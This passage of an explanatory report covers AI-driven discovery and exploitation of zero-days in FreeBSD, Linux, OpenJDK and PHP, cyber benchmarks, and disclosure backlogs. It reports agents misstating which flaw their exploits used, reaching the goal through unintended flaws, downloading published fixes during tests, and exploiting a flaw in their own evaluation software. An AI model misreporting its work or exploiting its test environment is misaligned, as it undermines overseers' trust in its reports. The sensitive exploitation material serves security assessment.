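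The sources disagree about whether an attacker needs to log in. Anthropic says no. FreeBSD's advisory says the overflow can happen before a client has authenticated itself, but limits remote code execution to "an authenticated user". In *rpcsec_gss*, the note attached to the fix, the developer markj (2026) wrote that an unauthenticated user could obtain remote code execution, so the advisory's stricter wording looks like a mistake. That wording may also explain why Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-4747* lists a CVSS score of 8.8 instead of 9.8, the same discrepancy as with EternalBlue.

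Outsiders have also exploited the flaw. Three days after FreeBSD's announcement, Calif, one of the teams that later reproduced wp2shell, used Opus 4.6 to build two working exploits in about four hours. Calif started from a published description of the flaw, and Carlini and colleagues point out that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance. The result shows that a skilled person with an older model could quickly turn a known flaw into a working exploit, but it doesn't test whether a model could both find and exploit a flaw alone.

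The critic also argues that the whole case is unimpressive. The company AISLE tested eight open-weight models on the flaw after its publication, and all eight detected it, including a small model that costs eleven cents per million tokens. But recognising a flaw that researchers have already picked out is much easier than searching an operating system for it. One of the models, Qwen3 32B, also classified the flaw as unexploitable, so detecting it didn't imply being able to exploit it.

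flyingpenguin's other argument is that Mythos Preview was only remembering. FreeBSD's code has the same ancestor as a program from MIT, where developers fixed the mistake in 2007, and the blog assumes that the model had seen that fix in its training data. This is possible, but the post doesn't show that the model made the connection. Human researchers also find new flaws by remembering old ones, and in this case FreeBSD's users were vulnerable until someone did. The old fix wouldn't have told the model how to write the exploit either.

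### OpenAI's Linux run

In November 2026 OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, about an automated search of the Linux kernel. ("Root" is the account with full control of a Linux machine.) The search ran in mid-October and used a model OpenAI hadn't yet released. ITPro's *Java4Shell* links the result to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI has offered to approved security organisations since 5 November.

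The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. A first group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts that a user with few rights can reach, about 7% of the total. A second group examined those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw on a virtual machine, and within 30 hours they had reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%). Mistakes in the model's reasoning accounted for only 3% of the findings the agents couldn't reproduce, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

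Agents next tried to exploit the most promising flaws on machines running an ordinary desktop version of Linux, with its standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working exploits, using 948 distinct flaws, that gave an ordinary user full control. They also showed that 291 flaws could leak information. OpenAI says the agents used at least ten techniques that were new to its researchers and to the outside experts it asked.

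The run, including the search and the failed attempts, cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's API prices, or about $1,280 per distinct flaw with a working exploit. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* also gives figures for a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol and for a test on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for exploits against a specially hardened Linux kernel.

| Run | Local exploits | Total cost | Cost per exploit |
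|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| Unreleased model, October 2026 | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
| OpenAI's system on the hardened kernel | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

The cost per exploit fell by more than half between July and October. It's unclear how much of this came from the model, because OpenAI may also have improved the rest of the system. Google has accepted 26 confirmed zero-day exploits for privilege escalation through kernelCTF in 2026, and OpenAI's agents produced 21 on the hardened kernel in 112 hours. But Google hasn't judged those 21, and OpenAI's estimate that they would earn about $1.5 million assumes that Google would accept them.

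The agents' reports of success were sometimes wrong. In an early run they claimed 200 exploits, but OpenAI's reviewers found that 20 of these had gained full control through a different unknown flaw from the one the agent was supposed to use. These exploits worked, but fixing the flaw named in the report would not have stopped them. OpenAI then added an independent check of which flaw an exploit actually uses. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), researchers also review each exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to Linux's maintainers.

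No one outside OpenAI has confirmed the total of 948 flaws. When OpenAI finished its ten-day scan and manual analysis, the maintainers had fixed 61 of them and were preparing fixes for another 43. People were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more. This is decent evidence that a large share of the flaws are real. It also suggests that other people had found some of the 948 independently of OpenAI.

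### Why these are not 948 ways in from the internet

The Linux exploits only give more privileges to someone who already has access to the machine, so none of them would let an outsider break in over a network. The search was also limited to code that a local user can reach, so it doesn't show whether the newer model could exploit the kind of remote Linux flaw that Mythos Preview failed to exploit in April.

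Local exploits are still dangerous when combined with remote ones. OpenAI now advises treating an ordinary account on a Linux machine without the latest patches as equivalent to full control, at least if the attacker has plenty of resources. It recommends extra layers of isolation, such as sandboxes, to limit the damage.

Tests on known flaws measure whether a model can write an exploit, but not whether it can find a zero-day. The Firefox trial had this limit because it used flaws that had already been found and fixed. So did a test in which Mythos Preview chose 40 known Linux flaws from a list of 100 and exploited more than half of them. Known flaws may also have published exploits. In a few cases in its Linux tests, Mythos Preview referred to published instructions for exploiting the flaw. Anthropic doubts that remembered exploits explain the results, since the model writes similarly sophisticated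 exploits for new flaws.

The FreeBSD exploit was zero-day remote code execution when the model wrote it, but it worked only on servers that had the right module loaded and lacked two protections that a modern Linux kernel would have.

The protections may also have become less effective. Carlini and colleagues distinguish measures that make an attack impossible without a further flaw, such as randomised layouts, from measures that only make it tedious. A person may give up after a week of tedious work, but an agent can carry on, and a company can run hundreds of agents at once. They expect the second kind of measure to weaken considerably, while the first should remain useful. The Linux results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because OpenAI has not published which protections slowed its agents the most.

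### Java4Shell

A flaw in widely used software can allow remote code execution and still be hard to exploit on most machines. Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938), which Calif disclosed on 17 November 2026, affects OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java on which most others are based. OpenJDK handles a few common tasks with hand-written machine code, which is faster but lacks Java's automatic length checks. One of these tasks is decoding Base64, a way of writing any data as plain text. Certain malformed input makes the decoder overwrite neighbouring memory.

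Calif researcher Quang Luong found the flaw with OpenAI's Codex agent, which ran on GPT-6 Cyber. Calif says that finding it took an hour, the first working exploit took two more, and the tokens cost less than $200. Luong directed Codex to complicated parts of OpenJDK. Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that most of the agent's early findings were useless, and that it found this flaw after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting.

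At first, the flaw lets an attacker influence when and where the decoder overwrites memory but not what it writes there, according to Hackaday. Calif used that limited influence to gain wider influence over the program's memory, then to read parts of it, and finally to run code.

Several other conditions have to hold:

- The server must run OpenJDK 17.0.6 or a later version without the fix.
- Its processor must support a particular set of instructions, called AVX-512 VBMI. Intel's server chips have had these since the Ice Lake generation and AMD's since Zen 4. ARM processors don't have them, so servers that use ARM are safe.
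- Java must already have switched to the fast decoder, which it does only after heavy use. The security company Upwind measured about 10,000 decodings, so a busy server may be vulnerable while an idle one is not.
- The application must pass a stranger's text to the decoder. Many do, because Base64 is part of a common method of logging in.

These conditions exclude many machines, but many others meet them. Endor Labs, a firm cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*, says the affected processors account for much of current cloud capacity.

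Even on a suitable machine, an attacker needs a separate exploit for each application, because each one arranges its memory differently. Calif says it achieved remote code execution without a login in the default configurations of six products, including Jira, Confluence and Jenkins, and with a login in five more. It is withholding those exploits while people update. The security firm VulnCheck reproduced the memory corruption and found that crashing a vulnerable server is trivial, but running code on it requires carefully preparing memory and having a way to learn addresses. Another firm, Blackpoint Cyber, crashed a Java application and extracted secrets from its memory. The evidence for remote code execution in the named products is still mainly Calif's own account.

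Oracle, which maintains Java, gave the flaw a CVSS score of 8.1, while Calif gave it 9.2. They used different versions of CVSS, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Changing attack complexity from low to high in the earlier example that scored 9.8 lowers that metric's weight from 0.77 to 0.44 and produces Oracle's score.

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221

Base score = 5.873 + 2.221 = 8.094, which rounds up to **8.1**

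That single rating covers the processor, the amount of traffic and how memory has been prepared, so an administrator can't tell from the score whether a particular server is at risk. VulnCheck and another firm, watchTowr, don't expect indiscriminate attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026), but VulnCheck does expect attackers to find narrow routes to remote code execution in specific applications. Nobody had reported a successful attack by 18 November, the day after the fix came out.

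## Why testing brings unknown flaws to light

AI developers often come across unknown flaws while testing what a model can do. In a cyber capability test, a model attempts a security task, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit, and developers record how often it succeeds. They run these tests before a release, partly to decide which safeguards the model needs. They want to know what a determined attacker could do with the model, so they give it nearly everything that would also help it find a zero-day.

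### Fewer refusals, better tools and more time

Publicly available models refuse many requests for help with exploits, so a test of such a model may show only that it refuses. Testers therefore use versions with fewer restrictions. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave 898 exploitation tasks to GPT-5.5, which completed 120 with OpenAI's safety filters switched off and none with them on. In 88.2% of the attempts with filters on, the filters stopped the agent before it had used any tools.

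OpenAI's own tests show the same pattern. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to vetted security professionals, completed 95% of the requests in an internal test of advanced security work, while the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on another test, RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra, the general model it is based on, refused them all at an access level called Daybreak Blue. Because Astra refused the tasks, its score of zero isn't evidence that it couldn't do them.

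Switching off the filters doesn't prevent every refusal, because developers also train models to refuse. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 ExploitGym tasks, so the 54 it completed may understate its ability.

Testers also provide tools and time. In ExploitGym, an agent could try its exploit against a remote copy of the program and reset that copy after a crash. An attacker can't do this with a hotel's live server, although they could practise on their own copy. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave two models up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits in the first half hour and almost none after that, while Mythos Preview was still producing new ones well after two hours. Extra time therefore seems to help some models much more than others, and a short test may underrate the strongest ones.

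Finally, the testers choose a goal that a program can check. Each ExploitGym target contains a flag, a random secret value that an agent can read only by running code with rights it shouldn't have. An agent that submits the right value must have broken in somehow, so testers can run hundreds of agents in parallel without judging every claim of success by hand.

### Real programs with flaws of their own

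Writing a large program just to test an AI agent would take years, so test designers mostly use existing software. That software contains flaws nobody has found yet, and an agent working on one flaw can run into another.

Some tests can't be passed without a zero-day. A model asked to break into a fully updated browser, for example, will almost certainly need an unknown flaw, because the publicly known ones are mostly fixed. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and parts of exploits in Chromium and Firefox during such a test, but didn't produce a complete exploit chain by itself. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which relays OpenAI's account, experts who later assessed GPT-6 Astra without its usual safeguards found that it could use unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers.

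Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a test built entirely on this idea. Irregular, an AI security lab, gives a model a goal on a real phone, database, online service or network with its normal defences. It plants no flaws and gives no hints. Many attempts will fall short of the goal, so Irregular also sets tripwires to detect partial progress. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to see which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, which suggests a new flaw.

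The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how hard such a task is, or whether it is possible. The task also no longer tests discovery if somebody publishes the flaw a week later. Irregular therefore records the exact software versions and date of each evaluation.

The software that runs a test can also have unknown flaws. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software during an evaluation in July 2026, and that the software's maker has since fixed it.

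### The arithmetic of repetition

A test usually consists of many attempts. If an agent has a chance *p* of finding a flaw in one attempt, it fails with a probability of 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others, all *n* of them fail with a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

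Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 2% chance per attempt and 100 attempts:

1 − 0.98^100 = 1 − 0.133 = **86.7%**

An agent that fails 98% of the time will probably find at least one flaw in 100 attempts. If each attempt costs $50, the 100 attempts cost $5,000 and produce two successes on average, or $2,500 per success. In general, the average cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by *p*, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If *p* were 0.2%, a success would cost $25,000 on average, and 100 attempts would have only an 18% chance of producing one.

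Failed attempts account for most of the cost. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost an average of $22.99 each, but all 898 attempts together cost about $31,000, or $259 for each of the 120 successes. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5 cost little per attempt but more than $450 per solved task on V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. GPT-5.5 averaged $19.23 per solved task across all the benchmark's targets.

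### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some targets are harder than others. noze reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first attempt. If every attempt at every task had that same chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96% of the tasks, but they solved 68.7%. Some tasks must have been easy for the model and others close to impossible, so most of the extra attempts failed.

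The same thing can happen in a search for flaws. If one program in five contains a flaw that an agent finds in 10% of attempts, and the other four contain nothing it can find, the average chance of success is still 2% per attempt. But 100 attempts on a randomly chosen program have only about a 20% chance of finding a flaw, rather than 87%. When they succeed, they find the same flaw about ten times. Making 100 attempts on every program would therefore cost about $25,000 per distinct flaw, ten times the figure from the simple formula.

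Varying how agents search makes their successes overlap less. In *CyberGym* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four agent harnesses with similar scores. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, almost twice as many as the best one alone. A stronger model can also find flaws that weaker models would miss however often they tried. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model found 81 new flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, although several generations of models had already helped to secure the browser.

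Repeating tests uncovers more flaws in practice. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws about 5% of the time, and in more than a third of the projects when the tests were repeated, according to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*. If the attempts were independent, eight would be enough to raise a 5% success rate to a third.

The $2,500 also excludes the cost of checking reports. If every attempt produces a report, and a reviewer paid $100 an hour spends two hours on each, checking costs four times as much as searching.

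Cost per real flaw = ($50 + $200) / 0.02 = **$12,500**

If an automatic check removes enough false reports that only one attempt in ten needs a reviewer, the cost falls to ($50 + $20) / 0.02 = $3,500. Giving the agent a goal that a program can check may therefore save more money than using a cheaper model.

### Reproducing known flaws: CyberGym

Security benchmarks differ in how much they tell the agent and what they ask for in return.

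| Test | What the agent receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | The code and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitGym | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | An exploit that runs code without permission |
| SEC-bench Pro | The code, the places to look and the type of flaw | An input that triggers the flaw |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Open-source code that contains planted flaws | The flaws and patches for them |

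CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 memory flaws from 188 projects, all of which Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already found. To reproduce a flaw, an agent must produce an input that crashes the version from before the fix but not the fixed version. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, according to a study that Wang and colleagues cite.

GPT-5 had the best result in the original paper, where it scored 22.0% on a sample of 300 flaws. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. CyberGym is therefore becoming too easy to separate the strongest models. A high score doesn't mean a model could have found the flaws without help. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of them with the descriptions, but only 3.5% with just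 the code.

Even these early models found zero-days, at first by accident. Some of their inputs also crashed the fixed version of the program, which meant that either the fix was incomplete or the input had triggered a different flaw. The researchers collected 759 such inputs and ran them on the newest versions of the programs. Thirty-five still caused a crash, and these led to nine previously unreported flaws, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. Other inputs showed that 18 old fixes were incomplete.

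The team then gave agents the current code of 431 projects, without any descriptions, and asked them to find whatever flaws they could. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 new flaws. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which they confirmed seven. Four flaws appeared in both sets, so the search added 25, bringing the total to 34. When the paper came out, maintainers had patched ten of them. The evidence for the rest was the researchers' own analysis.

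A follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), presents 920 flaws from 139 projects and requires an agent to do the whole job, from finding each flaw to patching it.

### Exploiting supplied flaws: ExploitGym

ExploitGym starts where CyberGym stops, by giving the agent an input that already triggers each flaw. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs (520), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel (193). Academic researchers designed the test with help from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some of whom are co-authors.

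In the main experiment, with the standard memory protections off and a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and GPT-5.5 120 times. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

By November 2026 GPT-6 Cyber had scored 48.5%, according to OpenAI, up from about 26% for GPT-5.5 and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores can't be compared directly with the paper's results. GPT-5.5 scored only 13% in the paper (120 of 898), so OpenAI must have tested it under different conditions.

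The agents also broke in through flaws the testers hadn't intended them to use. GPT-5.5 captured the flag 210 times, 90 of them through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Mythos Preview used a different flaw 69 times. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally, an agent decided the supplied flaw was useless and searched the program from scratch, in a few cases with a fuzzer.

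Many of these other flaws were probably not zero-days. The targets were old versions, so they contained flaws that developers had since fixed, and the models may have remembered some of them. Still, an agent that behaved the same way on a current version could find a zero-day while working on something else.

### Long searches in browsers and Linux: SEC-bench Pro

SEC-bench Pro gives the agent less to start from. It covers 344 known flaws in V8, SpiderMonkey (the equivalent part of Firefox) and the Linux kernel. Each has millions of lines of code. The agent is told which part of the source to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of error to expect, but not where the mistake is. It has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer.

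GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the tasks (58.4%). Opus 4.6 finished only 136 of its runs in time and solved far fewer tasks. Its success rate among the runs it finished was higher than GPT-5.5's, but those may have been the easier tasks. OpenAI has since reported 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

Triggering a flaw and exploiting it are very different skills. GPT-5.5 triggered 77% of the Linux flaws in SEC-bench Pro but exploited only 11% of the Linux flaws in ExploitGym. The two tests used different flaws and time limits, so the exact size of the gap means little, but it is large enough to matter. A model's score on a test like CyberGym may therefore be a poor guide to how many of the flaws it could use in an attack.

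The scores also depend on how the testers grade the answers. Lee and colleagues found that a rule like CyberGym's would have rejected 204 of 464 correct answers, partly because the fixed version sometimes crashed for a related reason. Instead, they ran each input on the old, fixed and newest versions and had a language model judge the results, which they then checked by hand. An agent's access rights also affect its score. In an earlier run, agents could test Linux flaws with full control of the machine. GPT-5.5 succeeded 73 times on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, but 49 of the 73 failed without that control.

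Running every input on the newest version also exposes zero-days, because a flaw that developers have fixed should no longer cause a crash there. The tests found two previously unknown flaws in V8, as well as one in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported. One of the V8 flaws let an attacker get around a sandbox. Google fixed it and paid a $20,000 bounty, which is much better evidence that the flaw mattered than a benchmark score would be.

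### Planted and transplanted flaws

Testers can also plant flaws in code themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built automated systems to find and patch flaws in open-source projects. The organisers had planted flaws in the code. The systems used language models, including Claude, and examined millions of lines.

Planting the flaws lets the organisers measure recall. But planted flaws may be easier to find or more typical than those programmers create by accident. Lbath and colleagues therefore count results on planted flaws as benchmark evidence, even when the surrounding program is real. By 2025, systems from the challenge were also finding and patching vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Those vulnerabilities can be real zero-days, since planting flaws in a program doesn't remove the ones it already had.

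ZeroDayBench (2026) moves known flaws into code that didn't have them. This keeps the flaws realistic, and even a model trained on the original report has to find the flaw in its new place. An agent that succeeds has found a flaw that is new to it, but not a zero-day in software that people use, because the testers put the flaw there.

### Remembered and looked-up answers

Most of these benchmarks use public flaws, so descriptions of those flaws may have been in a model's training data. The clearest warning comes from ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from known flaws in V8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on it. On a version that used flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%.

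Memory is an obvious explanation for such a drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Some evidence suggests that models do more than remember. An ExploitBench co-author quoted in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* said that Mythos Preview reproduced one flaw that human researchers had failed to reproduce for more than a year. The test also includes flaws for which nobody has published an exploit or a report.

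CyberGym tested for the same effect in 2025 by comparing how often each model reproduced flaws published before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the four models tested showed a statistically significant difference, but there were at most 142 newer flaws per model, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also can't rule out memorisation in later models, which may have been trained on much more discussion of these flaws.

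An agent with internet access can look up a known flaw instead of remembering it. In an early run of SEC-bench Pro that allowed internet access, some agents downloaded the published fix or an input that triggered the flaw. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in that run and 106 in the final, offline run. The researchers also changed the grading between the two runs, so internet access may not account for the whole difference.

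Zero-days are less open to this objection because there is no published report to copy. A model's training data could still include a similar mistake in another program, as Anthropic's critic suggested about the FreeBSD flaw. But a few confirmed zero-days can be better evidence that an agent can find new flaws than a high score on known ones.

### The UK's practice network

A cyber range is a practice network on which people or agents can carry out an attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses one called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts in 2026, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten.

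An improvement this large can come from a small gain in reliability, because the effect compounds over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 95.1% chance of success at each step to complete the range in two attempts out of ten, and a 98.9% chance to complete it in seven. Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that completed the range half the time in the long run would have about a 17% chance of completing it at least seven times in ten.

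Completing the range doesn't show that a model can find a zero-day. The designers divided a known route through the network into 32 steps, so an agent can succeed without discovering anything new. An attack of this kind can rely on stolen passwords, careless settings and flaws that already have a patch. The range mainly tests whether an agent can carry out a long plan and recover from mistakes. An agent might do that well without being able to find a flaw like the one in OpenBSD, and the reverse is also possible.

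A range can still reveal zero-days if it contains real products. Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial equipment, put one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant network and told it almost nothing. According to Dragos, the model found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software that manages data from protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers when something goes wrong. Neither Help Net Security nor ETV Bharat mentions confirmation from the software's maker.

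## What happens between a report and an installed fix

A flaw that an agent finds in a test stays dangerous until the software's maker repairs it and users install the repair. Agents have made flaws much easier to find, but the later steps still depend heavily on people, often a small team or a few volunteers. If reports arrive faster than these people can handle them, finding more flaws doesn't by itself make anyone safer.

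### Where reports get stuck

If a researcher reports the unchecked reservation code to the makers of the hotel booking program, someone has to triage the report by reproducing the flaw, checking whether anyone has already reported it, and deciding how urgent it is. The curl team triages six or seven reports for each vulnerability it confirms.

The repair here is a single line. Other flaws come from an early design decision that much of the program relies on, and repairing them can take months and break software that other people have built on the program. Developers test a fix to catch such damage and check that it removes the whole flaw, but they are tempted to test less when the queue is long. Hackaday relays a Reuters report in which experts and US officials blame rushed patches for recent outages at airlines and banks. Rushed patches don't explain every outage, since the faulty change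 behind a worldwide Microsoft 365 failure in November had run for three months without trouble.

Releasing a fix takes planning if other companies ship the software inside their own products. These companies need the fix before its public release so that their customers can update the same day, but it can leak from any of them. Somebody then has to install the fix on every machine. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report finding that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack.

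A modest rise in reports can create a large backlog. If a team can handle 20 reports a month and the number arriving rises from 20 to 30, the backlog grows by ten a month. After a year it holds 120 reports, or six months' work.

### What the public records show

Organisations published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025. They published 89,749 in the same months of 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, and the monthly count almost quadrupled over that period. In 2025, 46% of the records had a severity rating of critical or high, and between July and October 2026 the share was 56%. In software where the age of a flaw is known, severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

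AI is a likely cause of the increase, but nobody knows how much it contributed. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and most don't mention a tool. Records that credit an AI system rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That rise makes up about 4% of the total increase, but AI's share could be higher because someone who finds a flaw with a model's help can report it under their own name. Six organisations that issue records, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, account for two thirds of the growth, so changes in how a few of them work could also have contributed.

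Lbath and colleagues think the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far, though the evidence is indirect. Makers published 2.8 times as many records about flaws in their own products as a year before, while third parties published only 1.6 times as many. From 2019 to 2025, the number of records from makers about their own products never grew by more than 30% in a year. First-time finders also received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51%, as one would expect if finding flaws now takes less expertise.

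The time to fix has not changed noticeably. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on researchers' findings and gives makers 120 days to fix them. The median time to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest figure is 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixes. Chrome's developers became slightly faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system.

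The Zero Day Initiative's median is only partly reassuring because it leaves out flaws that makers haven't fixed, even those reported a year ago. The initiative's 120-day deadline also gives makers a reason to handle its reports first, so the backlog of other reports could grow.

### Bulk reports and selected ones

How many reports lead to a fix seems to depend on how the reports reach the code's owners. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes, some of which began before AI agents could find flaws.

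| How the reports arrive | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the project's own testing | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot (a fuzzing system for Linux), within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
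| | Patch the Planet (OpenAI and partners) | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| | XBOW | 1,060 | 12% |

The low rate for bulk reports isn't new, since syzbot's figures come from 2019 to 2023. Some of the AI programmes are recent, so maintainers have had less time to respond to their reports. Anthropic's two rows suggest that reviewing reports before sending them helps a great deal, although the two groups may contain different kinds of flaws. Review alone doesn't clear the backlog, though. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says its security engineers check findings before maintainers see them and help write patches, yet three quarters of that programme's reports were still open in November 2026.

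Makers that search their own code avoid part of this problem because the people who receive the findings can also repair the software. Lbath and colleagues cite three companies that shipped many times more fixes than before after scanning their own products. (That counts the fixes, not the flaws that remain.)

Mozilla has many of the same advantages with Firefox. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have helped search the browser, and Mozilla's developers can assess and fix what the models find. Firefox also downloads updates automatically, so users only have to restart it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports that Mozilla recently began releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. But Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can be visible before users receive it. For 18 fixes released in February and March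 2026, the median gap between the two was 19 days.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including all WordPress sites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two memory flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without logging in, even if the website's own code had no mistakes. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) outlines both. In the first (CVE-2026-109618), PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data and abandons the request, and its clean-up code may then treat the half-built data as complete. In the second (CVE-2026-109619), internal data outlives the request it belonged to, although PHP has already released the memory that held it. A later request may then use whatever is in that memory.

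PHP's developers had known about the out-of-memory problem since 2024. They didn't think it was urgent, and they debated how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, has one full-time employee and 14 contractors.

On 30 July 2026, Calif, the company that later disclosed Java4Shell, began auditing PHP at the foundation's request, using OpenAI's tools and its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Calif researcher Ryan Austin found an exploitable flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI's own researchers did so later that day. *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays this account from OpenAI.

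Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the problem by accident. In early August its researcher Sagi Tzadik asked an agent whether a known WordPress weakness also worked against Drupal, another program for publishing websites. Eight hours later the agent reported that the weakness didn't work there, but that it had noticed a problem in PHP. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, Tzadik at first thought the model was wrong, and his team spent several more days understanding and reproducing the flaw. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Cloudflare, which protects websites against attacks, also credits a fourth party, the security firm Quarkslab.

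OpenAI points out that people had failed to resolve the problem for two years, while researchers at Calif using AI showed how to exploit it within two weeks. The comparison is unfair because PHP's few developers had many other duties and Calif specialises in exploits. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. The models clearly helped, but nobody has tested how far the same researchers would have got without them.

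About 15 people worked on the fix, which required major changes to PHP's engine. The fix was ready 71 days after Calif discovered the flaw, within the traditional 90-day deadline but more than twice the 30 days that Project Zero and Anthropic plan to allow for such flaws.

### The leak

PHP planned to release the fix on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Most of the times below come from the foundation's account in *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (Mynavi News, 2026). Richter (2026) quotes the observations by Amazon and Cloudflare in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*.

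| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread on a forum and social media |
| 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
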